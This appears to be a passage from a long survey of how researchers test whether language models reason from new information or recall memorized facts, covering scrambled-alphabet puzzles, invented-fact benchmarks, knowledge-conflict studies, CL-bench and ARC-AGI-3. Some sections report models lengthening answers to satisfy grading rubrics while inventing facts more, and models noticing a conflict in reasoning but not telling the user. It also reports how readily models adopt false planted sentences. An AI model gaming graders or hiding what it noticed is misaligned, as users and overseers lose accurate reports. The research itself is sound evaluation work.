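The evidence on unusual tokens is less clear than Khouja and colleagues suggest. They put dashes between the letters of the foreign words so that a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, would process each letter separately. This didn't raise its score on the respelled problems, which they take as evidence against blaming the tokenizer. But the dashes also lowered its score on the original problems from 8.7% to 5.1%, close to its 5.0% on the respelled ones. Breaking up the tokens thus produced about the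 same drop as respelling, perhaps because it kept the model from recognizing familiar words. These scores are too low to settle whether the tokenizer is to blame.

### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Researchers have argued about extra work in most detail over letter puzzles such as this one: if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologist Taylor Webb and two colleagues reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most of these puzzles, and argued that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

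Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training, and tried puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. One such alphabet used in this debate begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r*. If *xylk* changes to *xylw*, *fztn* should change to *fztj*, because j follows n in the new order. A model that relies on the ordinary alphabet answers *fzto*.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger version with about 260 people and three GPT models. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the changed ones. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45%. The models could usually name the letter before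 or after a given one in the new order, so they seemed to understand the rule. On the most complex puzzles, people and models did badly with every alphabet, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the errors came from poor counting. To find the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, a model has to locate the current one in a list, and language models of the time were poor at counting through lists. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it did about as well as people. GPT-4 used code on its own, and only to find the positions of letters, so it still had to work out the analogy without code.

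This makes counting a plausible explanation, but the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to run code. The researchers told the ordinary version to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out long reasoning too. The improvement may have come from the code, the reasoning or both. Testing a third version that could reason in writing but not run code would have helped to separate the two effects.

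Counting also can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They asked people and models to fill in the missing number in a patterned grid. GPT-4 solved 81% of the puzzles when the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right, but 48% when it could be anywhere. People did slightly better when the gap could be anywhere. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a sample grid, and its accuracy barely fell when symbols replaced the digits. It seems to have depended on the usual layout, which is consistent with habit.

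In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) later gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models. The harder version uses letters two places apart in the alphabet instead of one. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
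| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People scored 51.5% on the harder version in the earlier study. GPT-5.4 no longer has GPT-4's difficulty. GLM-5.3's score halved between the two versions even though both use the same alphabet, so unfamiliar letters alone can't explain its extra errors on the harder one. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much the scrambling lowered the weaker models' scores.

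Another reason for caution is that the models may already be familiar with the scrambled alphabet. All the puzzles use the same one, and earlier researchers had put their puzzles and code online well before these models came out. Using a new scramble for each puzzle would be an easy way to check.

### Controls for the extra work

A comprehension check can show that a model has understood a new rule, but it usually tests a single step, so it can't rule out that the errors come from applying the rule several times in a row.

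A more direct control removes the extra work suspected of lowering the score and leaves the model to use the skill being tested, as when code handled the counting. If the score recovers, the model had the skill. Solved examples are less useful here because they also show the model the method. Another control adds the same extra work to the familiar version, as the dashes did in the original language puzzles. If the score falls just as far, the drop on the changed version is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

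As with the altered quadratic equations, the wrong answers are informative. In base 9, answering 89 to 27 + 62 points to the base-10 habit, while 90 or 110 suggests a slip in applying the new rule. Sums that need no carrying in base 9, such as 23 + 14, have the same answer in both bases. A model that gets these right and fails only when the answers differ has trouble with the new rule, not with the format of the question.

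For language puzzles, a tester can also check which evidence the model used. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), researchers delete one example at a time from a puzzle and record which questions become unsolvable. A model that still answers those questions correctly must have guessed or already known something about the language.

Testing human volunteers shows how much harder the new version is, as long as they have enough time and the researchers record how long they take. Models need comparable time to reason. If a model fails when it has to answer at once but succeeds after longer reasoning, as GPT-5 often did in chess, it has the skill but doesn't apply it reliably in quick answers.

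## The same questions about real and invented facts

A tester can also change the facts in a task instead of its rules, as in the Eiffel Tower example. In these studies, a model answers the same questions about a passage on real people and events and about a copy with invented facts. A model that relies only on the text it is given should do about equally well on both versions, while one that also uses facts it learned in training should do better on the real one.

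### Swapping a single name

Much of this work goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), which studied entity substitution. Their program looked for passages in which the answer to a question was a name, date or number, and replaced that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, the program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so the answer to the question of whom the United States fought in World War I became "Taiwan".

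The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = *o* / (*o* + *s*),

where *o* is the share of answers that repeat the original and *s* is the share that give the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 30 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The main models were versions of T5, an older language model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on similar questions. On questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion.

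The ratio depends both on how much a model has stored and on how far it has learned to rely on the passage it is given. Models trained with less relevant passages ignored the test passages more often. When the researchers added substituted examples to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

The altered text is also less natural. Human readers found the new answer grammatical in 84% of the passages, compared with 98% for the originals. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites a later finding that bad grammar alone can lower scores. More fundamentally, the rest of the passage still fits Germany, so a model that answers "Germany" may have read the passage and concluded that it contains a mistake.

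### Replacing every name and number

In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues avoid most of this conflict by replacing everything at once. The benchmark starts from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and similar texts on well-known subjects, such as space missions, companies and natural disasters. Each passage has 12 questions, three of each of four types. The types are finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time and other kinds of inference. Within each type, one question has an answer that changes with the facts, one has an answer that stays the same, and one can't be answered from the passage, so the model should decline.

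An AI agent marked the names, dates and numbers in each passage and drafted the rules for replacing them. The rules keep totals and the order of events consistent, and they keep a year within the century that the passage mentions. Fifteen people then checked the drafts, spending about two hours on each passage, and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. A program chose new numbers that satisfied the rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 invented the names, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia and the web. Ten invented versions of each passage give 12,000 questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

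One invented passage, about a country called Velanthor, closely follows the wording of Wikipedia's introduction to France, so the two can be compared directly. The question is how many years passed between the country's liberation and the start of its current system of government.

| | Liberation | Current system | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | France, 1944 | Fifth Republic, 1958 | 1958 − 1944 = 14 |
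| Invented | Velanthor, 1938 | Sovereign Pact Stability Council, 1949 | 1949 − 1938 = 11 |

A model that recalled French history would answer 14 to both versions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct answered 9 to the invented version, which is wrong but isn't 14. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning first, answered 11.

### What the models lost

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, and all of them did significantly worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers change, losing 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest losses were on inference questions, up to 15.7 points for one model. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the nine models, in points.

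| Correct answer | Finding a stated fact | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the facts | −5.5 | −7.2 |
| Stays the same | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Not in the passage | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The losses on questions that only ask for a fact stated in the passage are almost as large as those on reasoning questions, so much of the effect seems to come from reading the passage or producing the answer rather than from reasoning.

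Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores. Its accuracy over all the questions fell by only 3.37 points, from 95.67% to 92.30%, but that meant 1.78 times as many errors. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.37 points, from 78.25% to 76.88%, but it did much worse than Claude on both versions, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it reasons better.

### Recalled answers or familiar material?

The shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers that repeat the original one, was only 1.0% to 3.2% on the reasoning questions. It should be high if models were skipping the passage and giving a stored answer, which is the simplest explanation for these losses.

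These figures may be too low. In a follow-up test, the researchers calculated the rate for each question and averaged it over all questions, counting those without any wrong answers as zero. The main figures fit the same method. On questions about stated facts, six models have a rate of exactly 1.0%, which is one question in 100 but less than one of their 41 to 80 wrong answers. Claude's 2.0% on reasoning questions would then correspond to 6 of 300 questions. If Claude repeated the original answer in all ten versions of those six, that would be 60 of its 325 wrong answers, or 18%. The highest possible share is lower for every other model, so even in this extreme case most of the errors had another cause.

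A low rate is also unsurprising when every name is new, because nothing about Velanthor would prompt a model to recall French dates. The follow-up test therefore kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The four models' shortcut rates were still between 2.0% and 3.2%, though the same averaging problem applies. If stored answers had often helped the models with the original passages, those answers should have misled the models here, because the names were familiar but the correct answers had changed.

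The results better fit a broader familiarity effect, in which a model handles well-known material more reliably without reciting the answer. For example, it may keep track of who did what more easily when it already knows the people. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers counted how often the names in each passage appeared in Olmo 3 Think's training data and found no clear link between frequent names and larger losses. This test is weak because all the subjects were well known.

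They also tested passages with only some of the names and numbers replaced. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half, and most models scored lowest with 50% to 80% replaced. Claude scored 91.88% with 80% replaced and 92.30% with everything replaced. The dip may occur because a half-changed passage contradicts facts the model knows, while a fully invented one contradicts fewer of them. However, the recovery was less than one percentage point for every model, and the researchers don't claim it is statistically significant.

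Several other causes could contribute to the losses:

- **Odd names.** The instructions for inventing names ruled out ordinary first names, such as Henrik, and common place-name endings, such as *-ford*. A tokenizer probably splits the resulting names into more pieces, which may make them harder to copy.
- **Lost meaning.** "Fifth Republic" describes a system of government, but "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" sounds like a committee, even though the passage calls it a semi-presidential system.
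- **Faulty or harder versions.** People wrote and checked the questions with the original facts in view, so a missed rule would mostly affect the invented versions. New numbers may also be harder to calculate with.

Some results limit how much the invented names can explain. On the reasoning questions with changing answers, Claude gave 307 wrong answers with real names and new numbers, almost as many as the 325 it gave when everything was invented. The models also lost only about 2 points on the questions whose answers stay the same, even though these use the fully invented passages. But these questions don't require the model to write an invented name or a new number, and a recalled answer would still be correct.

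In another test with these unchanged answers, the researchers replaced either the names or the numbers and dates. Olmo 3 Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed, while Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. Neither model clearly lost points from the other change, so the cause may differ between models. The appendices contain no separate test of tokenization or of how natural the text is. Inventing people with ordinary names would be a simple way to check both.

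### Does more reasoning close the gap?

Step-by-step reasoning raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap between them. On reasoning questions, Olmo 3 Think scored 15.0 points higher than Olmo 3 Instruct with real facts and 12.6 points higher with invented ones, which widened the gap by 2.4 points. The two models had different post-training, so the reasoning may not account for the whole change.

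A cleaner comparison uses one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Effort | Real facts | Invented facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

The differences between the three gaps could be due to chance. High effort also gave lower accuracy than medium effort on both versions. These results cover a small model. In the main experiments, the GPT-OSS models ran at low effort and all models were instructed to give only the answer, so the largest models might lose less accuracy if they had time to reason and check their work.

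### Two parallel worlds

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, built a collection of linked documents in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names. They took about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed the people, places and organizations consistently. Ryan Reynolds became Derek Veylan, and his birthplace, Vancouver, became Metronis. George Vancouver, for whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. A language model wrote documents about the invented world, and the researchers put the real names back to produce the real version. Writing the invented version first makes it less likely to read more awkwardly than the real one.

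They define the knowledge advantage as

KA = *P*(real) − *P*(invented),

where *P* is a model's performance on a task. One task consists of 1,200 questions that combine facts from several documents, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" In the other, a model has to get from one page to another by following links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, in at most 30 steps.

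As a context-free check, the researchers first asked the questions without any documents. On a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answer, the six models scored around 20 on questions about real facts and close to zero on questions about invented ones. The advantage of about 20 points comes from parametric memory, since the models had no other source for the facts. On the navigation task, where models at first saw only the links on each page, the advantage was about 20 or 30 points, depending on the model.

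The next table shows how the advantage changed when models received more information.

| Added information | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: one search for documents | 4.0 points wider | 1.3 points wider |
| Questions: searches alternating with reasoning | 5.2 points narrower | 10.3 points narrower |
| Navigation: text of each page | 9.3 points narrower | 7.0 points narrower |

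The remaining gap on the questions came mainly from the search step, which found fewer of the needed documents in the invented world. When the researchers supplied ten documents that included all the necessary ones, models did at least as well on questions about the invented world as on questions about the real one. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names can distract a model by bringing up facts that aren't in the documents.

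On the navigation task, when GPT-5-mini saw only links, its written reasoning in 48% of steps mentioned a real person or place that it hadn't yet come across. The figure was 35% when it also saw the page text. Such knowledge helps a model choose links. A model looking for Brussels, for example, can choose the link to Ghent because it knows that both are in Belgium. The model has less knowledge to reason from in an invented world, so the gap on this task doesn't mean that it reasons worse there.

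The gap disappeared here when models had the right documents but remained in MemoReason. The tasks and models differ, and names like Derek Veylan are more ordinary than Tarvien Molquesp. MemoReason's real passages are also mostly Wikipedia introductions, which models have probably seen many times, whereas a language model wrote new documents about the real world for *SYNTHWORLDS*. Some of the loss in MemoReason may therefore come from familiarity with the text itself, and not just with the people and events it describes.

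Both studies improve on earlier work that used different questions for real and invented material. Tighidet and colleagues point to CofCA, a benchmark whose reported gap could come entirely from one set of questions being harder. Without matched questions, it is also impossible to calculate a shortcut rate, because there is no original answer to compare a wrong answer with.

### Changing one fact and asking again

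*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test that uses two copies of each passage. The copies differ only in one invented name, date or number, so the same question has a different correct answer for each. A model that guesses or gives a fixed answer may get one copy right, but not both.

The study is mainly about a method for writing documents into a model's weights, but it also tested an ordinary small model, Qwen3-4B, with the passage in its prompt. The model answered both copies correctly in 88.6% of pairs and gave the other copy's value in only 0.2% of its answers. Without the passage, it was right 0.4% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the model used the passage, though finding a stated value takes little reasoning.

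When the new value contradicted a well-known fact, such as the location of a landmark, the same small model followed the passage 84.7% of the time and gave the real fact 11.9% of the time, so its existing knowledge sometimes interfered.

The size of the change also affects whether a model follows the passage. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a passage about a 2006 census of an Iranian village and moved the date to 1966 or 2106. They also asked each question 32 times without a passage to measure how well a model could recall the answer. When models could reliably recall a fact, they quickly stopped following the passage as the change grew. When they could recall little or nothing about it, they still followed the passage more than 70% of the time, even after extreme changes. A test with one fixed change can therefore make the same model seem to follow passages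 or ignore them, depending on the fact and the size of the change.

### Trusting a false document

Following an altered passage usually counts as success in these tests, but it may be a serious mistake outside them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the five older models answered about 99% of questions correctly when the passages were accurate. When the passages were altered and only the true answer counted as correct, their accuracy was between 9% and 43%.

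Newer models also make this error. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In this second setting, models gave the false answer less often when the question was about a popular subject.

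Besides popularity, how often a fact changes also affects whether models follow an altered passage. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models follow altered passages more readily about facts that never change than about facts that change often.

Jeripity Venkata argues that the T5 models in the 2021 experiments stuck to memorized answers because entity substitution made the passages incoherent, while later studies used fluent false passages. That is plausible, but the T5 models were also much weaker than the later models and had trained on similar questions, often with passages that didn't contain the answer. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same current model both kinds of passage.

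The instructions also make a large difference. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, they almost always did. When told to use their own knowledge, they still answered from the document in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A tester who doesn't specify which source to use can't tell whether a model failed to process the passage or used what it learned in training instead.

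A careful reader could also give the document's answer and point out that it seems wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models do this. It used multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly without help, and added a document supporting a wrong answer. On most question sets, the models chose the document's answer more than half the time, and only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict.

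Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini and two open models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. So the chosen answer alone would not have shown that these models sometimes noticed the conflict and followed the document anyway.

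## Tests whose answers must be learned from the prompt

Some researchers put a whole body of new knowledge in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country, and ask the model to apply it to a case. This gives the model much more to learn than a passage with one altered date does. If the knowledge really is new, the model can't answer from what it memorized in training, so it has to find the relevant parts of the text, work out how they fit together and use them.

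### CL-bench

Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University released CL-bench, a large test of this kind, in February 2026. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Specialists wrote the contexts and tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The average prompt has about 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. Depending on the task, the model must give advice based on specialist knowledge, apply a set of rules, follow a procedure, find a pattern in data, or reason about a simulated environment. About half of the tasks build on earlier ones about the same context.

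The specialists made the content new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as a legal system with its own precedents or a programming language. They altered real material, such as historical events or scientific definitions. They also used real material that is obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a newly released product. The last method depends on guessing what the models' training data left out.

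One context is the documentation for an invented drone delivery system. An operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override`. The documentation contains no such function, and it requires a request for airspace clearance. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function and wrote an alternative plan, but the plan left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

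GPT-5.1 grades each answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, so Gemini's plan, which met two of four, received no credit. The average task has 16.6 criteria. Two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's grading more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found over 90% correct. An error rate of several percent still matters because models solve less than a quarter of the tasks.

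At launch, the ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) reported slightly higher scores of 27.6% for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi-K3. Its comparison leaves out the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may do better.

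### Near misses

Most of GPT-5.1's failures were partial, so its score of 23.7% may understate how much it learned from the prompts. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, reran the model at medium reasoning effort and found that it met 76.0% of the individual criteria while solving 22.6% of the tasks.

GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks. In about three-quarters of these, the criterion concerned a local requirement, such as a prescribed label, order or format, and the facts in the answer were correct. For example, a context may say that a log must contain the exact words `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever an event number is skipped. A model that notices the missing number but describes it in its own words fails the task.

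Such requirements are often in the middle of a long document, far from the question. Zhong and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.1 list every requirement it could find in the context before answering, then check its answer against the list and correct it. This raised the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. Checking and correcting without a list gave only 24.3%, so the extra computation explains just part of the improvement. GPT-5.1 could evidently recognize many of the requirements when told to look for them. Missing them without that instruction is a serious fault in an assistant, but a different one from being unable to reason with new knowledge.

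Context length is another possible cause of failure. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35% of the tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10% of those with more than 32,000. Models may lose track of long texts, or the long contexts may come with harder tasks. Giving models the same task with more or less surrounding text would help separate these explanations.

Scores also varied with the type of reasoning. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that required looking up and applying explicit legal provisions. Models did much worse when they had to weigh evidence and give legal advice, and they averaged only 11.8% on tasks about data and simulations. The models therefore seem better at applying a stated rule than at working one out. Dou and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how often a careful human reader would also miss one criterion out of 17.

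### What the context-free check shows

Dou and colleagues retested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks with the contexts removed, and it solved 0.9% of them. They take this as strong evidence that models have to learn from the context.

Strict grading makes this figure hard to interpret, because a model can have a good deal of knowledge about the tasks and still solve almost none of them. For example, a model with a 76% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would fully meet a task with 17 criteria only about 1% of the time (0.76¹⁷ ≈ 0.009). With the contexts, GPT-5.1 does far better than this because its failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

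The local requirements make the problem worse. By Zhong and colleagues' count, they account for just over half of all criteria, and about three-quarters of them, or about 7 per task, can't be inferred from the question alone. Without the context, a model could satisfy these only by luck, even if it knew every relevant fact from training.

The 0.9% figure is therefore good evidence that a model can't get full marks on CL-bench without reading the prompt, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge in the prompt is new. A more informative check would be to compare the share of *factual* criteria that a model meets with and without the context.

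*Learning to Learn from Context* selects training questions by having a model answer each one with and without the document. The researchers keep a question only if the model meets at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the difference is at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed this check on the first attempt, even though the researchers had already altered the documents to make recall harder. In one case, a model perfectly answered questions about a well-known technical standard without seeing it. After the researchers rewrote the standard with new names and numbers, the model scored almost zero.

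### Is the material really new?

Dou and colleagues call CL-bench "contamination-free". Wu, Xiao and colleagues traced the origin of its 500 contexts in what they describe as a rough, unofficial audit. They classed 277 (55.4%) as public documents, 36 as altered public documents, 184 as fictional and 3 as unclear. Public documents account for a smaller share of the tasks (44.0%) because the fictional contexts have more tasks each.

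Public documents in the training data undermine the claim that the necessary knowledge is absent from training, though they are not contamination in the strict sense, since the specialists wrote new questions about them. If recall helped much, models should do better on the tasks that use public documents. But the model that Wu, Xiao and colleagues later trained started out solving 9.0% of those tasks and 17.5% of the others. That is some evidence against widespread recall, although the tasks on public documents may simply be harder.

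The bigger risk now comes from the benchmark's published tasks and rubrics, which any model with a training cutoff after February 2026 may have seen. Dou and colleagues ran the context-free check only on GPT-5.1, so it can't rule this out for newer models.

### Learned skill or practice for the test?

The main aim of *Learning to Learn from Context* was to make a model better at such tasks. The researchers collected 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and internet standards. A language model changed the names and numbers in them, reordered their contents and wrote questions with rubrics. After the filtering described above, 9,625 questions remained. The researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on answers written by the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T. They then used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of rubric criteria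 an answer met.

The model's overall score on CL-bench rose from 13.7% to 24.6%. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved for each type of context.

| Contexts | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, including altered documents | 9.0 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Fictional or unclear | 17.5 | 31.1 | 32.9 |

The model can't have learned the fictional laws and games from other documents, so new factual knowledge doesn't explain the larger gain. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general way of reasoning. Its scores on other benchmarks offer some support. After both stages, it gained 7 points on a test of reasoning over long documents and almost 12 on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

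There are also good reasons to suspect that the training prepared the model for CL-bench specifically. The training questions cover 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject categories and use the same kind of rubric, and the reinforcement learning stage used CL-bench's own grading instructions. That stage also lengthened the median answer from about 1,500 tokens to 2,600, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. The researchers found that the model also broke the criteria against inventing facts somewhat more often.

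A companion benchmark, CL-bench Life, helps show whether the improvement extends to messier contexts. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, these include everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of people's activities. The trained model's score there rose from 8.4% to 13.8%, so some of the improvement carried over. The researchers also trained a second version on answers from a different model, GLM-5.2. It gained 11 points on CL-bench, reaching 24.5%, almost as high as the first version. But its score on CL-bench Life rose only to 9.1%, which suggests shallow generalization.

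Part of the gain may come from better general reasoning habits that the first version picked up from the larger model's answers. That version also improved by 7 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that come without documents. Fine-tuning another copy on the larger model's answers to questions without documents would show how much of the CL-bench gain comes from learning to use a context.

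### Removing one example at a time

*Load-Bearing Context* introduces the Question Damage Score, which predicts what should happen when a tester removes a single piece of the context. The researchers developed it for linguistics olympiad puzzles, where each piece is a translated example. Removing the whole context at once can't show which parts of it a model relies on.

For each example *j*, they find the set *U*(*j*) of words that appear in no other example. For each question *q*, they find the set *R*(*q*) of words from the examples that also appear in the question or its official answer. The score is

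*D*(*j*) = the number of questions *q* for which *R*(*q*) and *U*(*j*) share at least one word.

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so that example has a score of 2. If a tester deletes the example, a solver who relies on the remaining ones should be unable to answer those two questions. An example with a score of 0 is redundant by this measure.

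Of 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with a score above 0. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring example from every puzzle and told three models to answer "N/A" if they lacked the necessary information. Average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Small drops are expected because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the deleted example. More strikingly, GPT-5.4 didn't decline any puzzle that it had attempted in its original form, while Gemini declined only two and Claude only eleven.

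The researchers also had Gemini use the answer key to judge whether each shortened puzzle was still solvable. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its accuracy rose from 70% on the original to 90% on such a version. The organizers have published these puzzles, so Gemini may have recalled some of the answers.

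There are other explanations, which the researchers partly acknowledge. In 14 of the 21 cases, the two scores were the same, but Gemini may have got the damaged questions wrong both times. The other 7 cases were improvements, but some may be due to chance because there was only one attempt per version. The score also treats every word as indivisible, although a good solver can sometimes rebuild a missing word from parts that occur elsewhere. The score is most useful for finding individual questions where a correct answer would be suspicious.

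In principle, a tester could use the same method on CL-bench by deleting one provision of an invented law and checking whether only the rulings that depend on it change. The tester would first have to record what each criterion depends on, which is much harder for 10,000 tokens of prose than for a list of translated sentences.

### Learning over a series of tasks

Most of these tests give the model all the knowledge at once, but *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a system improves with experience. It has six series of tasks, including fixing bugs in one code base, forecasting sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Its abbreviation, CL-Bench, differs from the name of the unrelated Tencent test only by a capital letter.

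In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The database has obscure labels, such as `vrf` for whether a purchase was verified, and gives prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system can run at most 15 queries per question, and it earns more for using fewer. A system that remembers what it learned should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

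A high score alone could just mean that the model is good with databases. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once with the memory erased before each question. The normalized gain is

(*W* − *N*) / (*M* − *N*),

where *W* is the average reward with memory, *N* is the average without it, and *M* is the highest possible average. If a system earns 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The same model takes part in both runs, so anything it learned in training helps it in both. This makes the gain a cleaner measure of learning than a raw score. Dividing by the room for improvement also reduces the ceiling effect.

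The highest gain in the study was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the complete history of earlier tasks in its prompt. Systems with special memory tools generally did worse. One of them, ACE, gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, about twice as much as the full-history setup. Gain depends on the baseline, so it should be read alongside reward. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept written notes instead of the full history, it still gained 18.2%, but from a worse baseline, so its reward was far lower.

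Systems often held on to early mistakes even when the feedback contradicted them. None learned much from the series of medical studies, where correlations seem to have misled them. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same 12 systems, with a top gain of 24.1%. The models in them date from spring 2026 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

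### Finding the rules by acting

ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in game-like environments with no written rules, so the model has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and keeps some of the environments private, so models can't have memorized those.

ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against a human baseline of 100%. These scores alone don't show that the models can't learn unfamiliar rules.

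Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with a different harness, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new harness. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may have to keep rediscovering the same rules.

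The harness still made a large difference for the next generation of models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting and a lower cost. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that also preserved reasoning.

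These scores are strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules from experience, at least in small games. The models may have practised the format, since some of the environments are public and developers can build more like them. But a model that has practised on similar games would still have to discover the particular rules of each new one.

### Relying too much on the prompt

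A model may also score well on a context-dependent test because it habitually relies on whatever the prompt contains. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, studied how training can create this habit. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, and the researchers varied how many were about the right subject.

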